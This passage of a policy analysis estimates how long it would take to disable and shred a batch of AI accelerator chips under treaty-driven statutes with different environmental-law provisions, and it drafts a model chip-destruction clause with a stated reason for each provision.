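In 2006 Congress also authorized bonuses for contractors of up to $110 million for finishing destruction early and $55 million for closing a plant early, according to the U.S. Code. At the Army's estimate of $10 million for each month of delay, a $110 million bonus was worth paying if it saved about 11 months. A similar bonus for destroying chips early could tempt a contractor to rush the serial number checks, so the agency should pay only for chips with a destruction certificate.

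### One batch of chips under three statutes

A batch of 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 servers would weigh 162.5 tonnes. A plant that processed 65 tonnes and 4,000 serial numbers a day could shred it in two and a half days. Almost all the waiting would be for contracts, approvals and equipment.

The estimates below are rough and rest on these assumptions:

- The statute and the treaty take effect on the same day, and the technical body has already approved methods for disabling and shredding.
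- The chips pass the lead test, and a smelter buys the fragments.
- Under the streamlined statute, EPA and the destruction agency have finished the national standard and the environmental study by that day.
- A new plant goes into an existing building on federal land.
- No court stops the work.

All figures are in months. Steps that do not depend on environmental law take the same time in every column.

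| Step | Silent on environmental law | Streamlined | Full waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the chips where they are | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| **Existing recycler** | | | |
| Choose the recycler, sign the contract and arrange inspections | 2–4 | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Environmental review and permit changes | 0–12 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Move, shred and certify | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3–17 | 3–6 | 3–5 |
| **New federal plant** | | | |
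| Choose the site and contractor | 3–6 | 3–6 | 3–6 |
| Environmental review and permits | 6–12 | 1–3 | 0 |
| Install and test the equipment | 4–8 | 4–8 | 4–8 |
| Move, shred and certify | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 14–27 | 9–18 | 8–15 |

The month for moving and shredding includes the 14 days' notice that the draft treaty requires before anyone transfers chips. Disabling the chips would happen alongside the other steps, so the totals do not include it.

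An existing recycler could destroy the batch within the 120-day consolidation period under any of the three statutes if everything went well. A new plant could not, even with a full waiver, because choosing a site and installing equipment would take at least seven months. This delay alone would not breach the draft treaty, which sets no deadline for destruction, but working chips would remain in storage for a year or more. Disabling the chips would take one to three months under all three statutes, so the choice of environmental law would have little effect on how long they stayed usable.

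The 17-month upper estimate for a recycler under a silent statute assumes that federal payment makes the shredding a major federal action and that the agency takes the full year allowed for an environmental assessment. If neither assumption held, the silent statute would be nearly as fast as the others.

The streamlined figures depend heavily on preparation. A new federal rule often takes more than a year to write, so if a statute ordered EPA to begin writing the standard on the day the treaty took effect, permitting could at first be slower than with no special rule. Congress could avoid this by putting the numerical limits in the statute or by ordering EPA to start work before the treaty was final.

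A waiver would still save one to three months for a new plant. One successful request for a temporary halt could offset part of that saving, as at Mountain Valley, where the longer halt lasted 17 days.

### A model clause

The clause below would go into a chip destruction statute. It names the laws it changes because the Army still needed state permits even though the 1985 order, as it appears in the U.S. Code, begins "Notwithstanding any other provision of law."

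| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| The owner of each chip that this act orders destroyed shall disable it permanently, under inspection, on the treaty's schedule, or within 120 days if the treaty sets none. A pending permit does not postpone this duty. | A late permit would leave no working chips, and owners would gain nothing by causing one. |
| Plants shall destroy chips by shredding. Inspectors shall certify the destruction before the fragments go to a smelter. | A shredder needs a simpler air permit than a smelter, and certified fragments can travel as scrap. |
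| EPA shall set one standard for dust and lead at these plants and one test for hazardous residue. States may enforce these rules but may not add to them, despite the parts of RCRA and the Clean Air Act that let states be stricter. | Requirements would not differ between states or change partway through the work. |
| A plant has its waste and air permits once it certifies that it meets the standard, passes an exhaust test and admits state inspectors. The state may close a plant that breaks the standard. | Nobody would wait for an individual review, but a test could still reveal a fault like the one at Umatilla. |
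| A state has 90 days to decide on any other environmental permit after it receives a complete application. After that, EPA shall decide within 30 days. | A permit could not run nine months late, as Anniston's did, and no plant would win approval by default. |
| The agency shall complete one environmental study of chip shredding before it chooses a new site, and shall update it every two years. | Each site would need only a short check, and opponents would have less reason to call the study outdated. |
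| A disabled chip in registered storage does not become waste until someone removes it for shredding or disposal, or until two years have passed. | Owners would not break the recycling rules while waiting for a plant, and could not store chips indefinitely. |
| The agency shall hold public meetings before it chooses a site, pay the host county a fixed fee for each tonne, and pay the state's review and inspection costs whatever the state decides. | Residents would be involved while the choice was still open, and regulators would have enough staff without being paid to say yes. |
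| All other environmental and worker safety laws still apply. | Courts and officials could not read the clause as a general waiver. |
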